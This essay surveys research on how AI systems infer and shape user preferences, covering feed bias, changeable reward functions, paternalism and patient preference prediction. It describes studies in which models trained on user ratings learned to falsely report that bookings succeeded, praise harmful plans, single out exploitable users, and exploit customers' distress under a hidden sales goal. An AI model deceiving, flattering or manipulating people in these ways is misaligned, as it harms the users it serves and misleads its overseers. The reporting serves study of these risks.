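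Models sometimes reproduce human biases. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, report that 1,100 people showed a preference for the status quo in conversations with a chatbot, and that agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 reproduced it. In Zhang and Ma's tests, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known effects, while the other models reproduced between 5 and 7. The size and direction of this error therefore depend on the model, which makes it hard for a user to correct.

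*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how patients' stated values affected the medical advice of four models. The models were given two cases based on notes about patients with Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case had 13 versions, including one in which the patient stated no preferences. In the other 12, the patient took one side or the other on six matters, such as risk, cost, or whether quality of life matters more than its length. The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 to 5.

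| Model | Rating when the patient stated nothing | Average shift after a statement (points) | Shifted in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

These shifts are 13% to 27% of the 4-point maximum. (The paper's text also gives 3% to 7%, but that doesn't match its index.) The last column covers the eight statements for which Basu had predicted a direction.

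When the patient stated nothing, GPT-5.2's recommendations were 1.5 points more aggressive than those of Claude and Gemini, a larger difference than the average patient statement made to any model's recommendations. For these two patients, a clinic's choice of model could therefore affect the advice more than what the patient said. These defaults would matter even more when models predict the wishes of patients who can no longer express them.

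Small shifts aren't necessarily wrong. Chest pain may call for the same tests whatever the patient values, and a model that already recommends cautious treatment has little room to become more cautious. It is more worrying that all four models acknowledged the patient's values every time and nearly always reported that those values had influenced the recommendation, so a patient can't conclude from such a statement that her values made much difference.

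Basu tried six changes to the instructions for GPT-5.2 on the heart case. Making the model list the patient's values before it reasoned slightly reduced the average shift. Making it score each treatment against several criteria increased the shift and raised the share in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. The experiment was a pilot in which each version was run only once and no clinician checked the models' ratings of their own advice. It is better evidence that defaults differ between models than of how large those differences generally are.

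### When the system copies a habit

A system can also go wrong by following the user's behaviour too closely. The best-documented case is the Facebook audit mentioned at the start, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023). In the US part, 662 users shared their screens on video calls while interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in each person's news feed and noted the apparent race of the friends who had written them. The interviewers also asked users to rate how much they wanted to see each friend's post, from 1 to 7.

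In the US, among posts that users wanted equally, those by friends of their own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. Among 200 users in India, posts by friends of the user's own religion appeared 1.11 places higher. The US difference meant that a post by a same-race friend from the least wanted quarter ranked about as high as a post by a friend of another race from the next quarter up. Users' ratings showed little sign of a preference for their own group. Users might have hidden such a preference, but none of the 50 participants whom the researchers asked about the study's purpose mentioned race.

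Agan and colleagues attribute the gap to the quick, half-automatic way in which people scroll. In the researchers' model,

chance of engaging with a post = 1 / (1 + exp(−u × (1 − b)))

Here u is how much the user values the post. The bias b is zero for posts by her own group, and for other groups' posts it is larger when she chooses quickly. Suppose she values two posts equally, at u = 1, one from her own group and one from another. She engages with her own group's post 73% of the time. She engages with the other post 71% of the time if she deliberates and b is 0.1, but 65% of the time if she hurries and b is 0.4. A system that ignored b when interpreting her hurried clicks would infer that the other post is worth 0.6 to her instead of 1.

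Ranking then magnifies the difference. A feed that predicts a 73% chance of a click for one post and 71% for another always puts the first one higher, even though the user would often click on the second and skip the first. The higher post gets more attention, and the feed learns from the result. Among 104 US users, friends of the user's own race wrote 45% of the ten posts each user most wanted, 51% of the ten that Facebook ranked highest, and 60% of the last ten that the user had reacted to or commented on.

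Facebook's list of suggested friends showed no detectable bias, which supports the explanation, since people choose friends more carefully. Among 436 US users, the data rule out an effect of more than about 0.2 places, although in India they can't rule out one of 0.8. But the comparison is imperfect, because interviewers asked how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much the user wanted to befriend them, and the two rankings differ in many other ways that outsiders can't see.

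Laboratory experiments avoid that problem, but their results were mixed. In the first, 981 people chose films recommended by strangers with randomly assigned names. Participants favoured their own group by 1.4 percentage points when they had plenty of time and by 3.1 points when hurried by a fast countdown. In the second, with 753 white men, the figures were 0.8 and 0.5 points, and neither was statistically significant. In both experiments, ranking algorithms trained on the hurried choices favoured the participant's own group by about three places, compared with one or two for algorithms trained on the unhurried choices. Automatic behaviour is therefore a plausible but unestablished explanation for what Facebook's feed does.

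Calling the habit unwanted also requires a normative assumption. For convenience, Agan and colleagues treat people's slower judgments as their preferences, but they accept that nobody can know someone's true preferences for certain. Most people would probably agree with them about racial bias. The farmer's Friday burger is less clearly a lapse, because he may simply enjoy it.

If a company accepts the assumption, it can correct for the habit. Agan and colleagues suggest surveying a small sample of users to learn which kinds of posts people click on less than their answers would predict, and then moving those posts up for everyone. The system wouldn't need to know anyone's race. Without a survey, a company could compare quick behaviour, such as pausing on a post, with slower behaviour, such as writing a comment. If comments show less bias, they are the better guide. But Kleinberg and colleagues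 point out that a company can't tell from the data how much bias would remain if people deliberated more than they ever do on the site, so the designer would need a psychological theory to estimate the remaining bias.

These corrections rely on what similar users said or did, so they can again mistake what most users want for what a particular user wants. A feed that learned from most users to rank relatives' posts lower would also do this to someone who has thought carefully about it and wants to see her cousins' posts first.

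## What happens when the system changes the preferences it infers?

A feed that ranks posts from a user's cousins lower may also change how much she cares about them. After months of seeing few of their posts, she may scroll past the ones that do appear. The feed's prediction that these posts don't interest her was wrong at first but has since come true. Anyone who checked it against her recent clicks would conclude that it had been right all along.

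A system that earns reward for satisfying preferences can succeed by making people want things that are easier to provide. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. But its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than urging her to eat well. Alice goes back to eating fast food, now without guilt. She really is satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

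### A reward function that can change

A fixed reward function can't describe what happened to Alice. Carroll and colleagues write the reward function as R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Whenever the system acts, both the situation s and the state of mind θ may change, with probabilities

P(next s, next θ | s, θ, action)

The same action can therefore get one score from R_θ today and another next month. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no way of behaving scores best under every state of mind the person could reach. Even if a system knew θ perfectly at every moment, someone would still need to decide which state of mind's score to use.

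Suppose the woman who is learning to program uses an assistant for two months. At first, a month of explanations is worth 3 to her, and a month of finished code is worth −1 because she feels she is making no progress. A month of finished code makes her stop caring about learning. After that, a month of finished code is worth 4, and a month of explanations is worth −1 because they slow her down. A month without the assistant is worth 0 both before and after the change.

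| Who evaluates the two months | Explanations in both | Finished code in both |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial self | 3 + 3 = 6 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Her self at each moment | 3 + 3 = 6 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| Her final self | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

A system that maximised her initial self's score would give explanations, and one that maximised her final self's score would send finished code. Adding up her scores month by month favours explanations here, but only because the period is just two months. Over n months, explanations score 3n in total and finished code scores 4n − 5, so finished code scores higher from the sixth month on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two states of mind and a permanent change. If the changed person would give higher average scores than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by changing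 the person.

### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find a problem with each.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The self at each moment | Rewards changing people into someone easier to please |
| The final self | Rewards this even more, since earlier objections count for nothing |
| The initial self | Can hold people to wants they would have outgrown |
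| The selves the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve beyond that |
| The self at each moment, with no change to how preferences develop | Forbids welcome change too |
| The present self, one step ahead | Misses harm that comes later |
| One self that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every possible self, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | May permit only doing nothing |

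Some existing systems resemble the first two rows. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over a long period counts each click as it happens, so it uses the self at each moment. Raters judge chat assistants' answers after reading them, which is closer to using the final self.

Judging a system by the user's initial preferences can entrench harmful ones, although it looks safer because changing the user doesn't change the standard. If a user of a therapy chatbot endorses unhealthy thoughts when the developer records his preferences, the chatbot will keep encouraging those thoughts even if he would otherwise have come to question them. This objective can also reward the system for influencing the user. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep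 him there even though he was miserable.

Planning only one step ahead would protect the programming learner, since explanations score 3 in the first month and finished code scores −1. But it would also favor clickbait, which gets a click now and reduces the user's trust in the site later. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid this.

The last objective in the table is the most cautious. In the programming example it rules out both policies, because her initial self scores two months of code at −2 and her changed self scores two months of explanations at −2. It would allow a month of each, which the two selves score at 2 and 3. This compromise is odd because it counts the preferences of a self who might never exist unless the assistant created her.

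In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would score the first one at −100, but seeing it would change him so that he scores each later one at 100. Doing nothing is the only option that passes the cautious test. That seems right for conspiracy theories, but the same numbers could describe a man who dreads his first exercise class and then loves the rest, and many people would want him to get a push. Carroll and colleagues conclude that mathematics alone may not show which influence is good.

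### Training on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training a model on users' ratings leads it to manipulate those users. The researchers started with a small Llama model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users, who talked about habits such as gambling, asked whether to try something risky, wanted to book a ticket or asked about politics. These users rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process.

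When harmful replies could win good feedback from all the simulated users, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Its booking tool always failed, but it learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through. When a simulated pharmacist considered selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, the model called her plan "a clever one".

The researchers then changed the conversations about habits so that most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their bad habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could read a profile hinting at how gullible each user was, but it also learned to distinguish users without such hints. When half the users were exploitable and differed from the rest only in their favourite colour, it learned to use the colour to tell them apart. In another version the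 two groups started out identical, so the model had to tell them apart by their replies. In that version, 75% of its conversations with exploitable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others.

Filtering the training data helped only partly. Before each round of training, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly best. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In the conversations about habits, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Adding safety examples, in some runs up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in these conversations, but it improved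 the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, but the result is still a reason not to accept a system's stated concern for someone's interests as evidence that it serves them.

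The experiment shows that training can teach a model to find people whose ratings are easy to win, which is not quite the same as changing what they want. Most of the exploitable users wanted encouragement from the start. The case closest to Alice's was the advice on risky activities, where the model learned to leave out the drawbacks and many more users went ahead. Those who did had a good experience and gave higher ratings, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic. The experiment also involved no real users, and the models it tested are now old.

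Later tests have found milder versions of the same problem. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models mostly became more persuasive, and harmful content increased in most cases. One model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but the other's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

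*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tried this kind of training with real users. The company trained a much larger Llama model partly to earn the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users leave on about 0.1% of its chatbot's messages. In a live test, a small weight on these reactions raised them by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised them by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The most visible change was a more bubbly tone. With too much weight on reactions, the model could end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is much less serious than encouraging theft, but the test was not designed to find out whether a few vulnerable users got worse advice.

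Newer models can also target vulnerable people without any such training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the goal, but 12 of the models used customers' distress or money troubles to promote it. Real ratings may push models in the same direction, since Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which Claude users risked handing over their judgment received above-average approval.

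### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on how far an assistant can change people's views in everyday use. The participants, 3,160 registered voters from three US states, first spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

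| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |

The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, and the 0.034 only just passed the researchers' test for significance.

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But the small number of arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest openings, and were no more persuaded. A passing mention in a chat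 about something else may be a weak form of persuasion.

These users were also slightly more likely than the ordinary chatbot's users to call their chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, by a little over 0.1 standard deviations each. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably lose more users.

The lasting difference between the two methods may be smaller than the table suggests, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations over three weeks.

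These results are fairly reassuring about a company slipping a political view into its assistant's instructions. They are weaker evidence about the preferences an assistant acts on every day. Basic income seldom came up, but every time the programming learner asks for help, the assistant either explains or just sends the code. It could change what she wants without arguing, by getting her used to one or the other. Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions. They didn't train it on whether people changed their minds, and that kind of training can make a model more persuasive.

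### If influence is unavoidable

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers can't eliminate influence on people's preferences and should govern it instead. In their view, people partly form their preferences through what they do and the tools they use. After a hard choice, for example, people often come to value the option they picked more than they did before, especially if their initial preference was weak. An assistant that offers three options makes those easier to want than a fourth it left out. Personalisation can also affect how people use an assistant. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice daily for five days, and those with personalised models sought advice and shared information differently from the rest.

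Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within five constraints:

- It shouldn't set the person's urges, goals, commitments and values against each other for long.
- The person should endorse the result when looking back.
- The system should change preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed, compared with what would have happened under some baseline.
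- It shouldn't make factual mistakes behind the person's preferences any worse.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The baseline needn't be the absence of any help. For a student, it could be a human tutor.

One objection is that these constraints still need a standard for good influence. Suppose a learner's interest in programming would stay at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a human tutor. One assistant lowers it to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 over three months, while another raises it to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Both depart from the baseline by 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, so any limit on total departure that stops the first assistant also stops the second. Asking the learner at the end whether she endorses the change may not distinguish them either, because she might be content in both cases, as Alice was with her fast food. The rule about factual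 mistakes would forbid the invented bookings, but an assistant can reduce a learner's interest without telling her anything false.

Kanwal and Tran accept that someone must still decide which changes count as improvements. They add that limiting influence can be the wrong policy for a person with an addiction, who may need a large change. Even so, their constraints could rule out some clear abuses while people disagree about other cases.

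Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count when preferences change. Friends and teachers do manage this, but each of them influences relatively few people, whereas the limits a company chooses would apply to everyone who uses its assistant.

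## When may an inferred interest outweigh a stated wish?

An assistant that infers a student is making a mistake can tell her so and let her carry on. It can also act on the inference without telling her, for example by sending hints when she asked for finished code. Philosophers have long argued about when anyone may override a person's choice for that person's own good. Most of them were thinking of governments, which can fine or imprison people, so not all of their conclusions apply to software.

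### The person as final judge

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of letting people decide for themselves in *On Liberty* (1859). When an adult's conduct mainly affects himself, others may argue with him, warn him and press unwanted advice on him, but "he himself is the final judge". Mill thought that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and cares more about how his life goes. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions about people, which may be false and which they will often misapply to the individual even when they are true.

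A system that has recorded someone's screen for a year has much more information about them than Mill's outsiders had, but the evidence so far mostly supports his view. Hundreds of a person's own answers made digital twins only slightly more accurate, so their predictions still rested largely on general presumptions. People know less about their own habits, however, as those who analysed their chat logs found. An assistant may well estimate more accurately than the programming learner how often she asks for finished code, but probably not how much she minds doing so.

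Mill thought the strongest argument against the public interfering in purely personal conduct was that it would probably interfere wrongly, and in the wrong place. Even a fairly accurate system can be wrong most of the times it interferes. Suppose 10% of requests go against the user's interests, and a system catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the others by mistake. In 1,000 requests, it flags 80 real mistakes and 90 requests that were fine. If it overrode the user every time it flagged a request, more than half of its overrides would be wrong. If it only mentioned its concern, each of the 90 false alarms would take up a few seconds of the user's time.

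*On Liberty* also makes an exception for someone about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, he alone can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so others should only warn him. Mill doesn't apply this warning-only rule to children, or to people who are delirious or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

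An assistant will rarely be in the bystander's position, because it can usually warn the user before acting. The closest case is perhaps when a user tells an assistant with access to their bank account to pay a known fraudster. Even then, the assistant can hold the payment and explain why, which is a much milder intervention than seizing someone.

### The self a person might have been

An assistant that acts against a learner's stated wish is overriding her, even if deep down she wants to learn. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin describes how the reasoning used to deny this goes wrong. It starts from the sensible idea that people sometimes fail to pursue what they would pursue if they were better informed, so someone else may claim to know what they need better than they do. That claim implies, at most, that they wouldn't resist if they were as rational and wise as the person making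 it. The reasoning goes wrong when it concludes that they already want it, because each of them contains a "real" self that does. Anyone who believes this can ignore or bully the actual person and deny using coercion.

Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if he were different as what he does choose. He accepted that coercing a person for his own good may occasionally benefit him, but he objected to pretending that the person had agreed to it.

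Software can easily present an inferred interest as a stated wish. A user model might contain the line "User wants to learn programming" whether the user said so or a language model concluded it from her screenshots. If the assistant then withholds the code she asked for, its records will suggest that she got what she wanted, and reviewers will see no sign that her request was overridden. The user model should at least record whether each such line was stated or inferred.

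Berlin didn't think a person's present wishes should always be decisive either. If freedom were just the ability to do what one wishes, a tyrant or a "hidden persuader" could make people free by training them to want less. This is roughly what happened to Alice, whose assistant soothed away her worries about fast food. So Berlin's argument is a reason not to override people's actual wishes in favor of what an imagined version of them would want, but it doesn't imply that an assistant should take every wish at face value, least of all one it produced.

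### Was the choice voluntary enough?

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg wanted a rule that would allow some interference without anyone having to judge what is good for another person, so he based it on how voluntary the person's choice was. He accepted *soft paternalism*, which protects people from choices that aren't really theirs. He thought *hard paternalism*, which protects competent adults from choices they make voluntarily, was never a good reason for a criminal law.

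Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, lists what makes a choice less than fully voluntary. The person may be under duress, mistaken about a relevant fact, too upset to think clearly, reasoning badly, or deciding without much thought. Few choices are free of all these problems, so Feinberg required only that a choice be "voluntary enough", and he required more when the harm would be greater or harder to undo. By this standard, an assistant can order an unusual meal for a user who has had four glasses of wine, but it shouldn't sell her house if she asks that same evening.

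In a 1971 passage quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*, Feinberg also allowed temporary intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary. A government might do this by detaining someone, but an assistant can ask "Are you sure?" before it deletes five years of photographs, so it has less excuse for guessing whether the user means it.

Under this rule, an assistant couldn't justify overriding a user by predicting that she will thank it next year. Arneson imagines young people who choose to smoke because it suits their self-image, knowing that older people tend to regret having started. On Feinberg's view, their later regret doesn't make the present choice any less voluntary, and the present self is entitled to decide for the future one. The rule seems too strict when the prediction is reliable, but it does rule out an obvious abuse, in which an assistant overrides a user and then influences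 her to be grateful for it.

On the same view, people can limit their own later freedom. Alice told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If she asks for some tonight and it refuses, it is following one of her stated wishes over another, so it doesn't need to infer her interests. It would still have to decide whether she has changed her mind about the instruction or is just hungry.

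Arneson thinks Feinberg's arguments fail. Any right can be infringed a little or a lot, and a law requiring seat belts intrudes far less than a religious government that dictates how everyone must live. He argues that refusing to interfere on principle is fanaticism when the intrusion is slight and the person stands to lose a great deal. He also thinks an unusual choice may still be the person's own, because she can voluntarily act against her settled values, and impulsiveness may be one of her settled traits.

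The seat belt example is convincing because the evidence about seat belts is so good. An assistant that withholds code from the learner would rely on a guess about what she wants from her life, and on small studies of how people learn. It could satisfy Arneson's condition about slight intrusions fairly easily, for example by putting the explanation above the code, but it would find it much harder to show that she stands to lose a great deal.

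### Steering people without forbidding anything

Mild steering may be unavoidable. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, point out that many preferences are ill-formed, and that the starting point and the wording of the options will influence people whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a cafeteria has to put some food first, and people take more of whatever is there. Since the manager can't avoid influencing customers, she may as well do it in a way that makes them better off, as long as they can still have anything on the menu. Thaler and Sunstein later added that the customers should be better off "as judged by themselves".

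Like the cafeteria manager, an assistant has to choose an arrangement every time it replies. It can put the explanation before the code or after it, and neither order is neutral. But users can't easily refuse a default they don't know about. A cafeteria customer can see the cake behind the fruit, but a user can't see an answer that the assistant decided not to write.

Much depends on what it means for people to judge for themselves. Sunstein distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, people already know what they want and the steering helps them get it, as a satnav does. In the second, they agree that they have a problem with self-control and welcome help with it. The first two kinds are common. The third is harder, because people would be content with whichever outcome they were steered to, or because the steering itself changes what they like. The learner might come to like whichever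 kind of help she got, in which case the designer couldn't use her later judgment to choose the default.

For such cases, Sunstein suggests studying welfare directly, or looking at what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. Studying welfare directly requires an account of welfare, which the phrase was meant to avoid. Informed people's choices can provide a reasonable default for most people, but using them would again treat a minority as if they were the majority.

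The economists Robert Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux attack the whole approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that economists who correct people's choices for error assume that each person contains a perfectly rational agent, whose true preferences would appear if the person's psychological faults were removed. They see no evidence that such an agent exists, or that its preferences would be consistent if it did.

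Sugden and his co-authors imagine a character with perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. In the cafeteria, he may still feel more like cake when the cake is at the front, and more like fruit when the fruit is. He has made no mistake in reasoning, so correcting mistakes won't reveal which one he "really" prefers. If they are right, a system that searches the learner's data for what she would want without her biases may be looking for something that doesn't exist. Sugden and his co-authors go further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because they doubt that there is always a true reward function to identify.

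The argument is weaker where the error is plainly factual. A man who buys a television because he wrongly believes it has 8K resolution has made a mistake by his own standards, and we can say so without a theory of his inner self. The argument is strongest for choices about food, leisure and effort, where a person can want different things at different moments. These are also the choices that designers most often want to describe as against users' interests.

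### What people would want if they knew more

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most ambitious case for acting on idealised wishes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't give him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

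He then extends the idea from one missing fact to all of them. A person's *extrapolated volition* is what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more like the person she wishes to be. He proposes this as the goal for a future AI that is powerful enough to reshape the world and acts for humanity as a whole. The word "coherent" means that the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

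One advantage of this approach is that it doesn't impose someone else's idea of the good life on the person, because the extrapolation starts from her own values and includes her wishes about what sort of person to become. Another is that it can allow for moral progress. An AI that served the stated wishes of people 300 years ago would have helped many of them keep slaves. People today are presumably making mistakes of their own, which a system that only follows stated wishes could not correct.

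Extrapolation also doesn't have to involve Berlin's impersonation, since one can say that Fred would choose box B if he knew what was in it without saying that he has chosen it. Yudkowsky notes that a helper could tell Fred where the diamond is, let him look inside the boxes, or hand him box B. The extrapolation is the same in each case, so the helper can't use it to choose among them. If Fred is present, telling him seems better, since he may have a reason for wanting box A that the helper hasn't thought of.

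The main objection is that there are many ways to improve a person, and they can lead to different wishes. The programming learner shows how quickly this happens:

| What the improved version of her has | What that version might ask for |
|---|---|
| The facts about how people who rely on finished code tend to fare | Explanations |
| The same facts, and unlimited willpower | Explanations even for the tedious parts |
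| Memories of a year as a programmer and a year as a nurse | Help with applying to nursing school |
| A mind that works a thousand times faster | The bare documentation, which she would read in a second |

The last row shows that an improved self's wishes may be no use to the actual person. Philosophers fix this by asking what the improved self would want for the actual one. This removes the fourth answer, but the other three still conflict. The order of the improvements may also matter. She might end up wanting something different if she read the best arguments for a quiet life before the best arguments for ambition, rather than after.

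Yudkowsky anticipated this and advised caution when any of three measures is large. *Spread* is how far the possible extrapolations diverge, *muddle* is how much they contradict themselves, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. This sensible safeguard would permit very little for the learner. It would permit giving Fred the right box, because every plausible extrapolation agrees and he would accept the reason at once. The theory therefore supports overriding a stated wish most clearly in cases like Fred's, where telling the person would work just as well.

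### Deciding for people who cannot speak

Telling the person is sometimes impossible. Doctors often have to choose treatments for patients who are unconscious or have severe dementia, and they usually turn to a *surrogate*, such as a husband or a daughter. So researchers have been able to study how well people infer each other's wishes when they have to act on the result.

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes the two standards that surrogates follow. Under the *best-interests* standard, the surrogate picks the option that most promotes the patient's overall well-being. Under *substituted judgment*, the surrogate tries to decide as the patient would have. The two can lead to opposite decisions. If an unconscious Jehovah's Witness needs a blood transfusion to live, a doctor who thinks only of the patient's health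 would give it, but the patient would almost certainly have refused.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have chosen, and a moral claim, that others should act on the answer. Better predictions help only with the factual question. Someone who thinks a patient's current comfort matters more than her former opinions won't be persuaded otherwise by a more precise estimate of those opinions.

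Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires that measures affecting a person's legal capacity respect her "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention said that people should first get whatever support they need to make and express their own decisions. It added that if serious efforts to find out what someone wants have failed, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on a judgment of her best interests. Many countries still use a best-interests test. The committee's approach is relevant to assistants because it treats inference as a last resort even for people who have great difficulty communicating.

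### How often are relatives right?

To measure surrogates' accuracy, researchers ask healthy or recovering people what treatment they would want in an imagined situation, and separately ask their relatives to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than those assigned by law, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

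According to the review, talking about treatment beforehand didn't help either. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussions were associated with much higher accuracy, and another in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher. Perhaps a conversation needs some structure to be useful. Across the studies covered in the dementia paper, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

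Even these figures may overstate how accurately relatives predict a patient's wishes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

| | Patient would want the drug | Patient would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative predicted yes | 191 | 4 |
| Relative predicted no | 4 | 1 |

The relatives were right in 192 cases out of 200, or 96%. But nearly everyone wanted the drug, so guessing would have worked almost as well. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

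kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of relatives said yes, so they would agree by chance 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of the time. They actually agreed 96% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Only five patients would have refused the drug, and relatives identified one of them. Across the study's four scenarios, raw agreement averaged 76.5%, but kappa never rose above 0.18. An assistant's score for guessing its users' wishes also needs to be corrected for chance agreement.

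Relatives seem to make mistakes partly because they can't set aside their own wishes. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed that they should follow their partner's wishes, but their own still affected their decisions. Similarly, when models answered as other people in the digital twin studies, their answers stayed closer to the models' own defaults than to those people's answers.

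### Predicting patients with software

If relatives do this badly, a statistical rule might do as well. Shalowitz and colleagues wrote a simple rule which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't want it. They applied it to the scenarios from earlier studies that had the necessary data. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68% because the scenarios were easier than average.

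The rule uses only the patient's prognosis, which makes the result rather embarrassing for relatives but also means that the rule can't distinguish between patients with the same prognosis. In one national survey that they cite, 75% of American adults wouldn't want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule would predict the same wish for everyone, so it would be wrong about the rest.

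*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal in 2014. Their *patient preference predictor* would use large surveys to learn how treatment wishes vary with traits such as age, religion and education. Critics replied that even a correct prediction from a patient's demographic group doesn't respect her as an individual. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a personalised version, in which developers would train a language model on text by or about the patient.

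Researchers have since tested parts of both proposals. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the sort found in medical records, and a third used more information about the person's preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. This is good evidence that software can match relatives at predicting that decision, but the study covered no others.

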